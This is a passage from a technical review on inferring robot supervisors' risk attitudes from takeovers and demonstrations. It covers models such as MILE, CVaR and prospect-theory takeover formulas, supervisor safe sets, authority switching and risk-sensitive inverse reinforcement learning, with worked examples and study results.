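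- The first compares the predicted probability of a takeover with what the person did, at every time step. If the person takes over when the prediction was 10%, the loss is $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$. If they let the robot run, it is only $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.1$. This loss changes both networks.
- The second covers only the moments when the person had control. It makes the policy more likely to choose the actions that the person chose, and it leaves the mental model alone.

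A surprising takeover can therefore lead the learner to infer either that a better action was available or that the person expected something worse from the robot. After training, the engineers discard the mental model and keep the policy.

### How well MILE worked

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on four simulated tasks with simulated supervisors. After a single round of training on a handful of runs, it matched or beat every other method they tried. In a longer test on two of the tasks, it reached the simulated expert's success rate within ten rounds and then passed it. However, the simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to step in, so the results show that a learner benefits from knowing how its supervisor decides, but not that people decide this way.

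The real robot was a small arm that had to push an octagonal block through a matching hole. Its starting policy came from 120 human demonstrations and could not complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the competing methods barely improved.

Ten people then supervised the same arm. They took over around 30–40% of the time, so always predicting "no takeover" would have been right in 60–70% of cases. MILE's predictions were better than that, and better than those of an ordinary neural network trained on takeovers from earlier rounds. This is the most direct evidence for the formula, but the study was small. It also doesn't show whether the ten people were risk-neutral, because neither of the methods MILE was compared with allowed for a dislike of risk.

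It seems doubtful that people step in because their own action is considerably better than what they expect from the robot, as the model assumes. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked the corrections of their eight participants against a reference measure of value, and the human action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of them. People may well have *believed* that their action was better, which is enough for the formula to predict a takeover, but a robot that treats every correction as an improvement will often be wrong.

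The formula also depends only on the present moment, whereas people often wait to see whether the robot recovers. Psychologists have models for this kind of waiting, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person acts. *Knowing When to Move* (2026), which covers such models of behaviour in traffic, cites a recent application to drivers who take over on their own initiative. A cautious driver could have a lower boundary and so act on weaker evidence.

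### What the takeover cost can hide

Korkmaz and Bıyık set $c$ and $\sigma$ by hand for each task. The last column below, calculated from their values, gives the chance of a takeover when the person's own action is no better than what they expect from the robot.

| Task | $c$ | $\sigma$ | Chance of a takeover with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft (simulated) | 3 | 1 | 0.1% |
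| Pressing a button (simulated) | 150 | 200 | 23% |
| Opening a drawer (simulated) | 60 | 75 | 21% |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 75 | 175 | 33% |
| Inserting a block (real arm) | 70 | 100 | 24% |

The value of $c$ is 50 times as large when a robot presses a button as when it lands a spacecraft, mainly because log-probabilities come on different scales in different tasks, not because stepping in takes 50 times as much effort. In the simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık also tuned $c$ so that takeovers happened less than 30% of the time. So although they introduce $c$ as the effort of stepping in, in practice they choose it to produce a reasonable rate of takeovers.

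A dislike of risk is easily mistaken for a low $c$. If a supervisor takes over at 2% because they dislike risk, an engineer who tunes $c$ to match will set it to 2 instead of 10. The predictions for that aisle will be good, but the engineer will wrongly believe that takeovers are nearly effortless for this person.

An older model instead represents a person's caution as doubt that the robot will succeed. Chen et al. (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, showed 222 people videos of a robot clearing a table and asked them before each object whether to intervene. Participants knew the points at stake. For a wine glass, they gained 3 points if the robot succeeded, lost 9 if it failed and got nothing if they intervened. A risk-neutral person should leave the glass to the robot if they think it has more than a 75% chance of success. The model assumes that people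 choose noisily based on expected points, and its only free parameters describe how likely they think the robot is to succeed. Someone who put that chance at 90% but intervened because they hated losing 9 points would therefore look like someone who put it below 75%.

Engineers can reduce the problem's effects without solving it. The robot hand in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) learns to predict takeovers and uses the prediction to avoid actions that would provoke one. The designers kept the prediction out of the robot's estimates of long-term reward so that operators' habits would not distort them. The robot still behaves cautiously around a cautious operator, but that caution doesn't change its estimate of what the task rewards.

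### Adding a risk attitude

The fix for the formula itself is to replace the average over outcomes with a risk measure. Let $Z$ be the uncertain cost of letting the robot run, and $\rho$ any risk measure. If the result of a takeover is certain, then

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\rho(Z) - c}{\sigma}\right).$$

With conditional value at risk, letting the robot run scores $pL/\alpha$, so the probability of a takeover becomes

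$$P(\text{takeover}) = \Phi\left(\frac{pL/\alpha - c}{\sigma}\right) \quad \text{for } p \le \alpha.$$

For larger $p$, the probability stays at $\Phi((L-c)/\sigma)$.

Expected utility and prospect theory fit in too, once their scores are converted back to units of cost, usually by using the *certainty equivalent*, which is the sure loss that the person finds exactly as bad as the gamble. The table shows what each model predicts in the aisle at a 5% risk of a crash, with $L = 100$, $c = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$.

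| Supervisor | Score for letting the robot run | Probability of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral ($\alpha = 1$) | 5 | 16% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 10 | 50% |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.25$ | 20 | 98% |
| Exponential disutility, $\theta = 0.02$ | 13.9 | 78% |
| Prospect theory, 1992 medians, clean run as reference point | 8.3 | 36% |

So the same robot, danger and costs can lead to a takeover in one case in six or in almost every case, depending only on the supervisor's attitude to risk.

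The formula also shows how completely $c$ and $\sigma$ can hide that attitude. Multiplying the top and bottom of the CVaR fraction by $\alpha$ gives

$$\frac{pL/\alpha - c}{\sigma} = \frac{pL - \alpha c}{\alpha \sigma}.$$

The right-hand side describes a risk-neutral supervisor with a takeover cost of $\alpha c$ and noise of $\alpha\sigma$. A person with $\alpha = 0.25$, $c = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$ therefore behaves exactly like a risk-neutral person with $c = 2.5$ and $\sigma = 1.25$ at every risk up to 25%. At higher risks, both take over almost every time. An engineer who is free to choose $c$ and $\sigma$ therefore cannot tell from takeovers in this aisle, however many there are, that the supervisor dislikes risk.

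This match depends on where the errors come from. The formula adds them to the final comparison of costs, so the chance of a takeover rises over a narrower range of crash risk for cautious people. With $\alpha = 1$, it rises from 16% to 84% as the risk of a crash goes from 5% to 15%. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the same rise happens between 1.25% and 3.75%. If people instead misjudge the probability of a crash by a percentage point or so in either direction, the range is equally wide for everyone. Both assumptions are reasonable, and an engineer who picks the wrong one may misjudge how cautious somebody is.

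### Two kinds of uncertainty

A supervisor can be unsure what the robot will do next and what will happen as a result. MILE uses the mental model to average over the robot's next action, and $Q$ is already an average over that action's consequences. A risk measure could replace either average or both, and which it replaces makes a large difference.

Suppose the robot has a 20% chance of swerving towards a shelf, and 25% of swerves end in a crash. The overall risk of a crash is then 5%, and the penalty for a crash is 100. For a supervisor with $\alpha = 0.1$, letting the robot run could have any of the following scores.

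| Where the supervisor applies CVaR | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (risk-neutral) | 5 |
| To the consequences of each action, then averages over actions | 20 |
| To the robot's action, after averaging over consequences | 25 |
| To the final outcome, whatever led to it | 50 |
| To the consequences of each action, then to the action | 100 |

In the second row, a swerve scores 100 because the worst tenth of its outcomes are all crashes, and swerves happen 20% of the time. In the third, a swerve scores its average of 25, but the worst tenth of the robot's actions are all swerves. If a takeover scored 30, supervisors in the second and third rows would usually let the robot run, while those in the last two would step in, although all four have the same $\alpha$. An estimate of $\alpha$ therefore means little unless the modeller specifies which uncertainty it applies to.

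MILE's log-probabilities recover differences in whatever score the person uses to choose among actions, and that score need not be an average. If a person rates each action by its worst consequences, the learned policy will include that caution, and the robot will copy it without anyone having measured it. The average over the robot's predicted actions is a separate step in the formula, so an engineer could replace it with CVaR without changing the rest of the method.

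### Has anyone fitted such a model?

No published model seems to fit CVaR or prospect theory to takeover data. The risk-sensitive formulas above are therefore derived by combining MILE with standard risk measures, and no experiment supports them yet.

*Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines a closely related decision, that of drivers whose automated car suggests what to do. In the study, 315 people rated combinations of suggestion and decision from −10 to 10, on the assumption that the car was always right. Avoiding a collision when the car advised it scored 5.6 on average, and ignoring that advice scored −4.0. When the car advised that there was no need to avoid anything, going ahead scored 2.8 and avoiding anyway scored 0.3.

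Zhang and colleagues then weighted the ratings by the car's stated accuracy to find the best decision. On these averages, a driver should trust a car that reports no danger only if it is right more than about 79% of the time. In a simulator, 54 people who had enough time to decide came within about 15% of the best achievable score. Under time pressure, people tended to make the cautious choice whatever the car suggested, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to risk aversion. But their formula has no parameter for loss aversion or distorted probabilities. The ratings assume a car that is always right, so they are close to pure task preferences. Someone could combine them with the choices people made at 60%, 90% and 99% accuracy to estimate a risk attitude.

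Researchers have applied prospect theory to related problems. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (2019) uses it to model the decisions drivers make when they interact with other cars. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a robot uses it to predict what a human partner will do. People finished a shared task more efficiently with that robot than with one that assumed noisily rational choice, and they preferred working with it. They were acting alongside the robot, not deciding whether to take over from it, but the result is a reason to expect that prospect theory would help with takeovers too.

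### Supervisors with a mental keep-out zone

Some models don't use probabilities. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) assume that the supervisor has a mental picture of the robot's *safe set* and steps in when the robot reaches the edge of it. A safe set contains every state from which the robot can still be sure of avoiding an obstacle, even if disturbances such as gusts of wind affect it in the worst possible way.

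That edge may be in the wrong place because the supervisor misjudges how the robot moves. The supervisor may also leave a margin $\mu$ and act some way before the point of no return. To fit the model, McPherson and colleagues calculate a safety value for each state, which is positive inside the safe set and falls to zero at its edge. They do this for a range of beliefs about how sharply the robot can turn. For each belief, they set the margin to the average safety value at the moments when the person stepped in, and the noise to the spread of those values. They keep the belief that makes the observed takeovers most likely.

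A simpler case shows how a mistaken belief differs from a margin. A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. A supervisor who thinks its brakes are half as strong will step in 4 metres from the obstacle, and so will one who judges the brakes correctly but adds a margin of 2 metres. At half the speed, the first supervisor steps in at 1 metre and the second at 2.5 metres, so a learner that observes them at several speeds can tell them apart.

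In the experiment, people first decided when to step in as simulated vehicles drove at obstacles. They stepped in 440 times, and in 397 of those cases the vehicle could still have turned away in time. They then supervised teams of vehicles that each had a 20% chance of failing to notice an obstacle. People made an average of 12.5 unnecessary interventions per trial when the vehicles kept to the true safe set, but the average fell to 7.3, close to what the model had predicted, when the vehicles kept to the safe set learned from the person supervising them.

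A third team, which treated every obstacle as twice its real size, did at least as well, with 4.7. The difference between the second and third teams was not statistically significant, and people had no clear preference between them. So the study is good evidence that people act at the edge of something like a mental safe set, but weaker evidence that a robot needs to learn each person's safe set.

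A dislike of risk could enter this model through the margin $\mu$ or through the disturbances. A person whose risk envelope contained every distribution would guard against the worst possible disturbance, so a less cautious supervisor would consider a smaller range. The simulated vehicles faced no disturbances, so only the margin could reflect a dislike of risk, but a slow reaction time or a wish for smoother driving could also explain a wide margin. McPherson and colleagues excluded anyone whose fitted safe set was less cautious than the true one, so their results don't cover supervisors who tolerate more danger.

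### Switching when the costs justify it

Three papers from 2026 approach the question from the other direction and calculate when a person *should* take over. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Flip-Team*, consider a person and a robot who share the same costs. A takeover attempt costs the person $h$ and succeeds with probability $q$. If $V_A$ is the expected future cost with the robot in control and $V_H$ the expected future cost with the person in control, an attempt is worthwhile when

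$$h + qV_H + (1-q)V_A \le V_A, \quad \text{or} \quad V_A - V_H \ge \frac{h}{q}.$$

In the aisle, $V_A - V_H$ is $100p$ and $h$ is 10. With a reliable takeover button, the threshold is still 10%. If the button works only half the time, the threshold rises to 20%, because the person incurs $h$ whether or not the button works.

The robot can also request a handover, at a cost $a$. If the person agrees, the takeover is certain to succeed. Acting alone therefore makes sense only if $q$ is at least $h/(h+a)$. When $q$ is lower, requesting a handover is better than acting alone whenever a change of control is worthwhile.

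These costs are averages, so the theory is risk-neutral. Its only random element is whether the takeover attempt works. To include risk aversion, a modeller would first have to add the chance of a crash and then replace the average with a risk measure. With CVaR and small $p$, the aisle's threshold becomes $\alpha c/(qL)$. A supervisor with $\alpha = 0.2$ and a button that works half the time would step in at 4%.

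In a companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), Banik and Hovakimyan keep the same equations but treat $q$ as the person's tendency to take over. They propose estimating it as the number of takeovers divided by the number of opportunities to take over. This is convenient but mixes up a person's habits with the reliability of the controls. Someone who takes over often because they dislike risk would get a high $q$, and the software would treat them as an alert operator. The method has not yet been tested with real people. In a simulation of a descending drone with an invented supervisor, switching by these rules had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant automatic control.

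*When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) includes an explicit parameter for risk. It models a person who supervises AI agents on a long project, such as writing software, where one error can lead to more. The person can work with the AI and check what it does, or leave it to work alone. The best plan maximises the project's benefits minus the costs of working, checking and switching, and minus a penalty of $\frac{\eta}{2}$ times the project's *quadratic variation*. This is a running total of squared changes in the quality of the work, so sudden large losses count heavily. The risk parameter $\eta$ measures how much the decision-maker dislikes instability.

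In their simulations, the person's share of the work depended strongly on the assumed conditions. When the AI started in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time if errors were half as likely as in the standard case to set off further errors, and 74% of the time if they were one and a half times as likely. Raising the fixed cost of human work from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the person's share from 76% to 14%. An observer who didn't know the person's costs could easily mistake a low cost of working for a dislike of risk.

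Applied to the aisle, the penalty adds $\frac{\eta}{2}L^2$ to the cost of each crash, so the threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{c}{L + \frac{\eta}{2}L^2}.$$

With $\eta = 0.08$, a supervisor would take over at 2%. Like exponential disutility, this model is sensitive to scale. If both costs were ten times larger, the same supervisor would take over at about 0.24%. The penalty applies to sudden improvements as well as losses, although supervisors don't seem to worry about sudden improvements. Yan and colleagues chose $\eta$ themselves rather than estimating it from behaviour. A learner could estimate it by assuming that people follow the optimal plan with some random error, but it would then treat every departure from that plan as noise or an attitude to risk.

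## How is a risk attitude recovered from demonstrations?

Most methods for inferring a risk attitude come from research on people who do a task themselves, such as driving a car, rather than watch a robot. Researchers call a recording of someone doing a task a *demonstration*. Takeover logs also contain demonstrations, because the supervisor drives the robot after taking over.

### Ruling out probabilities

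*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for inferring the risk attitude of a person who has a coherent risk measure. Such a person prepares for the worst distribution in a set of probability distributions called their risk envelope, which the method tries to find. In the method's basic form, the learner already knows how bad each outcome is for the person. It starts with every possible distribution and uses each observed action to rule some out.

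Suppose a supervisor has taken over in the aisle and is driving the robot at $u$ metres per second. A worker might step out in front of it. If nobody does, the supervisor's cost is $(2-u)^2$, because they would like to drive at 2 metres per second. If somebody does, the cost is $9u^2$. The true probability that somebody steps out is 2%, and a risk-neutral supervisor who knew this would drive at about 1.7 metres per second. This supervisor drives at 1. The learner then takes three steps:

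1. It finds the distributions under which the observed action would be the best one. If $q$ is the probability that somebody steps out, the average cost is $(1-q)(2-u)^2 + 9qu^2$. At the best speed, the slope of this curve is zero. At $u = 1$ the slope is $-2(1-q) + 18q$, which is zero only if $q = 10\%$.
2. It finds the highest average cost that the observed action has under any of those distributions. Here there is only one, and the average cost is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 9 = 1.8$.
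3. It rules out every distribution under which the observed action would cost more than that on average. At 1 metre per second the average cost is $1 + 8q$, which exceeds 1.8 whenever $q$ is above 10%.

A single observation has removed every probability above 10% from the envelope. If the envelope had contained 20%, the supervisor's worst average cost would have been at least 2.6, and slowing down would have reduced it.

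In general, if $\tau$ is the highest average cost from step 2 and $Z(i)$ is the cost of the observed action in outcome $i$, every distribution $q$ in the envelope satisfies

$$\sum_i q(i)\,Z(i) \le \tau.$$

This inequality describes a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With three outcomes, the possible distributions form a triangle, and each observation can cut off part of it along a straight line. In a simulated test of this case, the remaining set was close to the true envelope after about 20 observations.

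Singh and colleagues later proved that the method converges under certain conditions. The learner needs unlimited demonstrations without mistakes, from situations that densely cover the region of interest. For every outcome, the cost must also be *strictly convex* in the action, which means that its graph curves upwards like a bowl and has only one lowest point. The cost must meet two milder technical conditions as well. The remaining envelope then predicts the person's action exactly in every situation in that region.

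The theorem guarantees correct predictions, but the remaining envelope may still be larger than the true one. At half a metre per second, the supervisor's cost is 2.25 whether or not a worker steps out. A supervisor whose envelope runs from 2% to 30% and one whose envelope runs from 2% to 100% would both choose this speed, so the learner can't use the choice to distinguish between them or to rule anything out.

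Convexity also fails in ordinary situations. A driver who meets a pallet in the middle of an aisle can pass it on the left or the right, but the average of the two actions would hit it. Each cut is still valid in such cases, but Singh and colleagues leave open whether the predictions converge.

A more practical weakness is that the method treats every action as deliberate. If the cautious supervisor briefly lets the speed drift up to 1.6 metres per second, the learner permanently rules out every probability above 2.7%. No remaining distribution could then explain why the same supervisor usually drives at 1 metre per second.

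### Planning ahead and allowing for slips

Driving in traffic is harder to analyse than choosing one speed, because a driver prepares for what the car ahead might do and then reacts to what it does. To make a cut, the learner would need to know how the driver would have reacted to each manoeuvre the other car might have made, but a recording contains only the reaction to the one that happened. Majumdar and colleagues estimated the missing reactions for drivers who plan one manoeuvre ahead. The calculation becomes intractable for longer plans, so Singh and colleagues replaced the cuts with a maximum-likelihood method, which searches for the envelope that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

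They first reduce the driver's options to a menu of typical steering and pedal movements, which a clustering program extracts from the recording. They describe the envelope as a shape whose flat faces point in fixed directions but can move in or out. Each option $\hat{u}$ on the menu then gets a score,

$$\tau(\hat{u}) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_i q(i)\left[C_i(\hat{u}) + F_i(\hat{u})\right],$$

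where $C_i$ is the cost over the next planning period if the other car makes manoeuvre $i$, and $F_i$ is roughly the best score the driver could achieve after that. The program works out the scores for the last period first and then moves backwards. The driver chooses among the options by Boltzmann choice, so the probability of each option is proportional to $e^{-\beta \tau(\hat{u})}$. Finally, the program adjusts the faces of the envelope, along with the weights of the different costs, to make the driver's recorded choices as likely as possible.

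Suppose the speeds on the menu in the aisle are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres per second, and $\beta = 2$. A supervisor whose envelope reaches up to 10% would choose 1 metre per second about 55% of the time, compared with about 26% for one whose envelope reaches only 2%. Observing that speed once therefore roughly doubles the odds of the first envelope relative to the second, and a single mistaken choice no longer rules out the supervisor's true envelope.

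The method loses the guarantees of the original because its cuts no longer enclose the true envelope and the program may reach only a local optimum. It also reapplies the worst case at each planning period, so a driver's caution compounds over time.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested the likelihood method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant had to follow a lead car, the "erratic driver", as closely as possible without overtaking or colliding. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car performed one of four manoeuvres, chosen at random regardless of what the participant was doing. The probabilities were 30% each for carrying on as before, accelerating and braking, and 10% for changing lanes. The participants knew about the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities.

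Each person practised for about a minute, then drove for a minute to provide training data and another minute as a test. The lead car made the same sequence of moves for everyone. The model assumed that drivers looked two manoeuvres ahead, choosing from 15 movements in the first period and five in the second. The envelope had eight faces, which set an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each manoeuvre.

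For comparison, the researchers fitted a risk-neutral model with the same menus and look-ahead, which averaged over outcomes using their true probabilities. The table shows how much smaller the risk-sensitive model's average errors were across 51 test segments of 1.5 seconds each. A negative number means the risk-neutral model did better.

| Driver | Distance behind the lead car | Forward speed relative to it | Sideways position relative to it | Sideways speed relative to it |
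|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 12.7% | 10.7% | 8.7% |
| 2 | 22.0% | 23.1% | 22.2% | 22.9% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 5.0% | −2.7% | −3.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | −0.3% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
| 5 | 13.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 14.9% | 13.0% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| 7 | 3.9% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 3.0% |
| 9 | 18.6% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 14.9% |
| 10 | 10.1% | 10.4% | 21.4% | 22.5% |

The errors in distance were about 11% smaller on average. Driver 4 stayed about three car lengths behind, and the fitted envelope was small and showed no particular bias, so the two models made nearly the same predictions. Driver 2 stayed about six car lengths behind and often braked earlier than necessary. When the gap had shrunk to less than four lengths, the risk-sensitive model gave an 89% probability to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model predicted that driver 2 would most likely move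 even closer. The risk-sensitive model did noticeably worse in four segments, all when the cars were far apart and little was at stake.

These results are good evidence that a model with an adjustable envelope predicts cautious drivers better, but weaker evidence that it measures how much those drivers dislike risk. In driver 2's envelope, the probability that the lead car would brake ranged from about 50% to 85%, although the true figure was 30%. Such an envelope could come from overestimating how often the car brakes rather than from disliking risk. A risk-neutral model with a mistaken probability might have predicted driver 2 almost as well, but the study didn't include one.

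Driver 5's envelope is harder to interpret. It put a very low probability on the lead car braking and barely constrained the probability of it accelerating, yet Driver 5 braked early to keep a safe distance. Someone who hardly expected the lead car to brake would have had little reason to do that.

Some of the overall gain may come from having more adjustable parameters. The average improvement in sideways position was also about 11%, which fear of a rear-end collision doesn't obviously explain. Singh and colleagues regard the two models as comparable on sideways errors, because these were small for both and the main danger was a rear-end collision.

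### Learning from surprises

*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ratliff and Mazumdar, 2019) instead models the person as someone who has learned the task by trial and error and reacts differently to good and bad surprises.

Their model is a version of Q-learning, a standard method in which a learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it compares the estimate with what happened. The difference is the surprise:

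$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s,a).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the new state. Ordinary Q-learning changes the estimate by a small multiple of $y$. Ratliff and Mazumdar replace $y$ with $v(y)$, where $v$ is a value function like the one in prospect theory, with parameters for loss aversion and how sharply the curve bends.

Suppose a supervisor in the aisle gives bad surprises five times as much weight as good ones, and $v$ is otherwise a straight line. If $x$ is the cost they come to expect from letting the robot run, a crash is worse than expected by $100 - x$ and a clean run is better than expected by $x$. The estimate settles where the weighted surprises cancel out:

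$$5p\,(100 - x) = (1-p)\,x.$$

At a 2% risk of a crash, this gives $x \approx 9.3$, almost as bad as a takeover, which has a loss of 10. The supervisor's threshold for a takeover is a crash risk of about 2.2%, whereas with equal weights it would be 10%.

This model measures surprises against what the person has come to expect, so the modeller doesn't have to guess whether a clean run or a takeover is the reference point. But the equation above holds only after long experience. Supervisors of a reliable robot may never have seen it crash, in which case an estimate based only on their own experience would leave crashes out.

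The program infers the parameters by gradient descent. It starts with a guess, works out the resulting $Q$, and turns it into action probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the recorded actions, adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises that probability, and repeats. This calculation is difficult because changing a parameter changes $Q$ in every state at once. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that, under certain conditions, the program can find these changes by repeating a calculation much like the one for $Q$ itself. They also had to alter the standard prospect theory curve slightly, because it can be infinitely steep at the reference point.

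They tested the method in a *grid world*, a simulation in which an agent moves between squares. Each move went in the intended direction 93% of the time and otherwise in a random one. Some squares gave small rewards or penalties, and the run ended at a square worth +1 or −1. The researchers trained artificial agents with five kinds of behaviour, from risk-seeking to strongly loss-averse, and recorded 1,000 runs of each. In every case the recovered model reproduced the agent's most likely path. With the altered curve, the model's probabilities for sets of actions differed from the agent's by at most 1.0% to 1.3% on average.

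The test involved no human participants, and it was fairly easy because the learner knew the rewards and the exact amount of random error in the agents' choices. The researchers also compared behaviour rather than parameters, so the result doesn't show that the method found the right degree of loss aversion.

### When the reward itself is uncertain

So far, chance has affected only what happens. In practice, how good or bad each outcome is can also vary. One takeover may delay a supervisor by ten seconds, while another that looks the same delays them by ten minutes. The method in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2026) learns a probability distribution of rewards for each state and action, where most methods learn a single number.

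Standard IRL looks for rewards that make the demonstrator's average return at least as high as the learner's. Wu and colleagues use a stricter condition, *first-order stochastic dominance*, which requires that for any level of return, the demonstrator is no more likely than the learner to fall below it. The program adjusts the reward distributions to reduce violations of this condition and trains a policy that is cautious about the returns those distributions imply.

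In one test, an agent could go to a goal with a reliable reward or to one whose reward varied widely. It chose the reliable goal in nine of ten runs. From those ten runs, the method inferred that both goals had high rewards and that one goal's reward varied. An earlier method that matched only averages did not detect the variation.

The method assumes a risk attitude rather than inferring one. The engineer chooses the risk measure in advance, and the main experiments used CVaR over the worst 5% of outcomes. The estimated variation presumably depends on that choice, because a learner that assumed a risk-neutral agent would have to explain the avoided goal by a lower average reward.

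The method does well when the assumption is right. Wu and colleagues trained a simulated running robot to be cautious about a penalty that applied 10% of the time when it ran too fast. From ten demonstrations, their method reached an average score of 3,469, close to the demonstrator's 3,540. Direct imitation scored 2,828, and an IRL method that assumes risk neutrality scored 1,259. Further tests showed that the exact risk measure mattered little as long as it was not too far from the demonstrator's.

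Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure to future work, so an engineer would need a rough idea of a supervisor's risk attitude before using this method. They also compare 15 earlier IRL methods and credit only three, including Singh and colleagues' method, with inferring risk-aware behaviour.

### Yellow lights, towers and mazes

*When Humans Aren't Optimal*, the 2020 study in which a robot used prospect theory to anticipate a human partner, tested the theory more directly with people by comparing it with noisily rational choice in several tasks.

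In the first task, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would make them late and lead to a smaller fine. Most people stopped whether the chance of a red light was 95% or 5%, although at 5% it was better on average to keep going. The two models were about equally accurate at 95%. At 5% the prospect theory model was much more accurate, and its fitted parameters implied that people overestimated both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it.

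The noisily rational model couldn't have matched these choices. It uses Boltzmann choice, which, when there are only two options, never gives the one with the lower average reward a probability above 50%, however random the person is. If most people pick that option, the model can't predict it.

In the second task, people could build a stable tower of cups for a guaranteed 20 points, or an unstable one for a 20% chance of 105 points. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, but people working with a real robot arm built the stable one in 75% of trials. Standard prospect theory predicts that the typical person would prefer the unstable tower, because under Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates from 1992, a 20% chance of 105 points is as good as a guaranteed 23. A model with several free parameters can almost always match one percentage, and the study's model fitted better because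 the researchers estimated new parameters from the choices in an online version of the task and scored the model on those same choices.

A third experiment provides stronger evidence because it tested the models on new choices. Seventeen people played two maze games in which the rewards had a 5% chance of being different from usual. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one maze and used them to predict that person's moves in the other. Prospect theory did significantly better. In the test maze, 12 of the 17 people gave up a guaranteed 2 points for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 gave up points to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. A coherent risk measure that includes the true odds could explain the second choice but not the first.

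The second choice is more relevant to supervisors, because taking over usually means accepting a small loss to avoid a rare large one. More recent work has used prospect theory to learn what people want as well as to predict what they will do. Tung and colleagues, whose simulated users compared pairs of robot actions, consider prospect theory still underexplored as a way to learn preferences.

### From steering to takeovers

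Whether to take over is a yes-or-no choice, so it gives less information than a choice of speed. In the example above, driving at 1 metre per second showed that the highest probability in the supervisor's envelope was exactly 10%. Suppose the same person only watches the robot, and the penalty is 10 for a takeover and 100 for a crash. Letting the robot run shows only that the highest probability of a crash in their envelope is at most 10%, while taking over shows only that it is at least 10%.

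The half-space method gets even less from a takeover than this suggests. When the supervisor lets the robot run, the method can rule out every distribution with a crash probability above 10%. It can't rule out any after a takeover, which only shows that the envelope contains at least one distribution at or above that level. A log of only takeovers would therefore leave the learner with the set it started with. The convergence theorem doesn't apply either, since it assumes the supervisor can adjust their action smoothly.

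Well-selected yes-or-no choices can still locate a threshold. Suppose a consistent supervisor's threshold lies between 0% and 16%. A test at 8% halves the range, and three more tests, each halving what remains, narrow it to one percentage point. An ordinary log is much less efficient because a competent robot spends most of its time at risks well below 1%, where almost any supervisor would let it run. Staging a few dozen risky moments in a simulator may therefore be more informative than recording months of routine work, if people behave the same way in both.

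A learner needs to observe more choices when the demonstrator sometimes picks the worse option by mistake. *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulations in which a program observes an artificial agent's choices and, after each one, updates the probability of each risk measure on a list of candidates. When the agent picked the better option only 60% of the time, the program needed about 100 rounds to make a preliminary identification. If the agent's true risk measure was missing from the list, the program could assign nearly all the probability to a similar one. A high probability may therefore mean only that the other candidates fit worse.

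Of the methods above, Singh and colleagues' likelihood approach is the easiest to adapt. The menu shrinks to two options, and the probability of a takeover becomes

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\rho(Z) - c)}},$$

where $\rho(Z)$ is the supervisor's score for letting the robot run. This curve has nearly the same shape as the one in the previous section, which came from MILE's formula. The main difference is in the data. A minute of driving gave Singh and colleagues about 40 choices among 15 movements. A minute of watching a robot may also include 40 decisions, but most or all of them will be to do nothing.

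The supervisor's driving after a takeover could fill some of this gap, because it consists of continuous choices. A learner could estimate a risk envelope from how fast and how close to obstacles the person drives, then check whether it predicts when they take over. The envelope may predict takeovers poorly, because someone may accept more risk when driving themselves than when the robot is driving.

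## Can a supervisor's risk attitude be told apart from their task preferences?

A supervisor's takeovers alone are often not enough to tell their risk attitude apart from their task preferences. Suppose Ines and Tom take turns supervising the robot in the aisle. Both assign a cost of 10 to a takeover, and a crash does 100 units of damage. Ines assigns a cost of 1 to each unit, so a crash has a cost of 100 for her, but she evaluates risks by CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$. Tom is risk-neutral but assigns a cost of 2 to each unit, so a crash has a cost of 200 for him.

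When the probability of a crash is $p$, Ines scores letting the robot run at $pL/\alpha = 100p/0.5 = 200p$, as long as $p$ is at most 50%. Tom's average loss is also $200p$. Both take over when $200p > 10$, that is, when $p$ is above 5%. If only $p$ varies, we can infer the ratio $L/\alpha$ from a log of their takeovers, which is 200 for both, but we can't infer $L$ or $\alpha$ separately.

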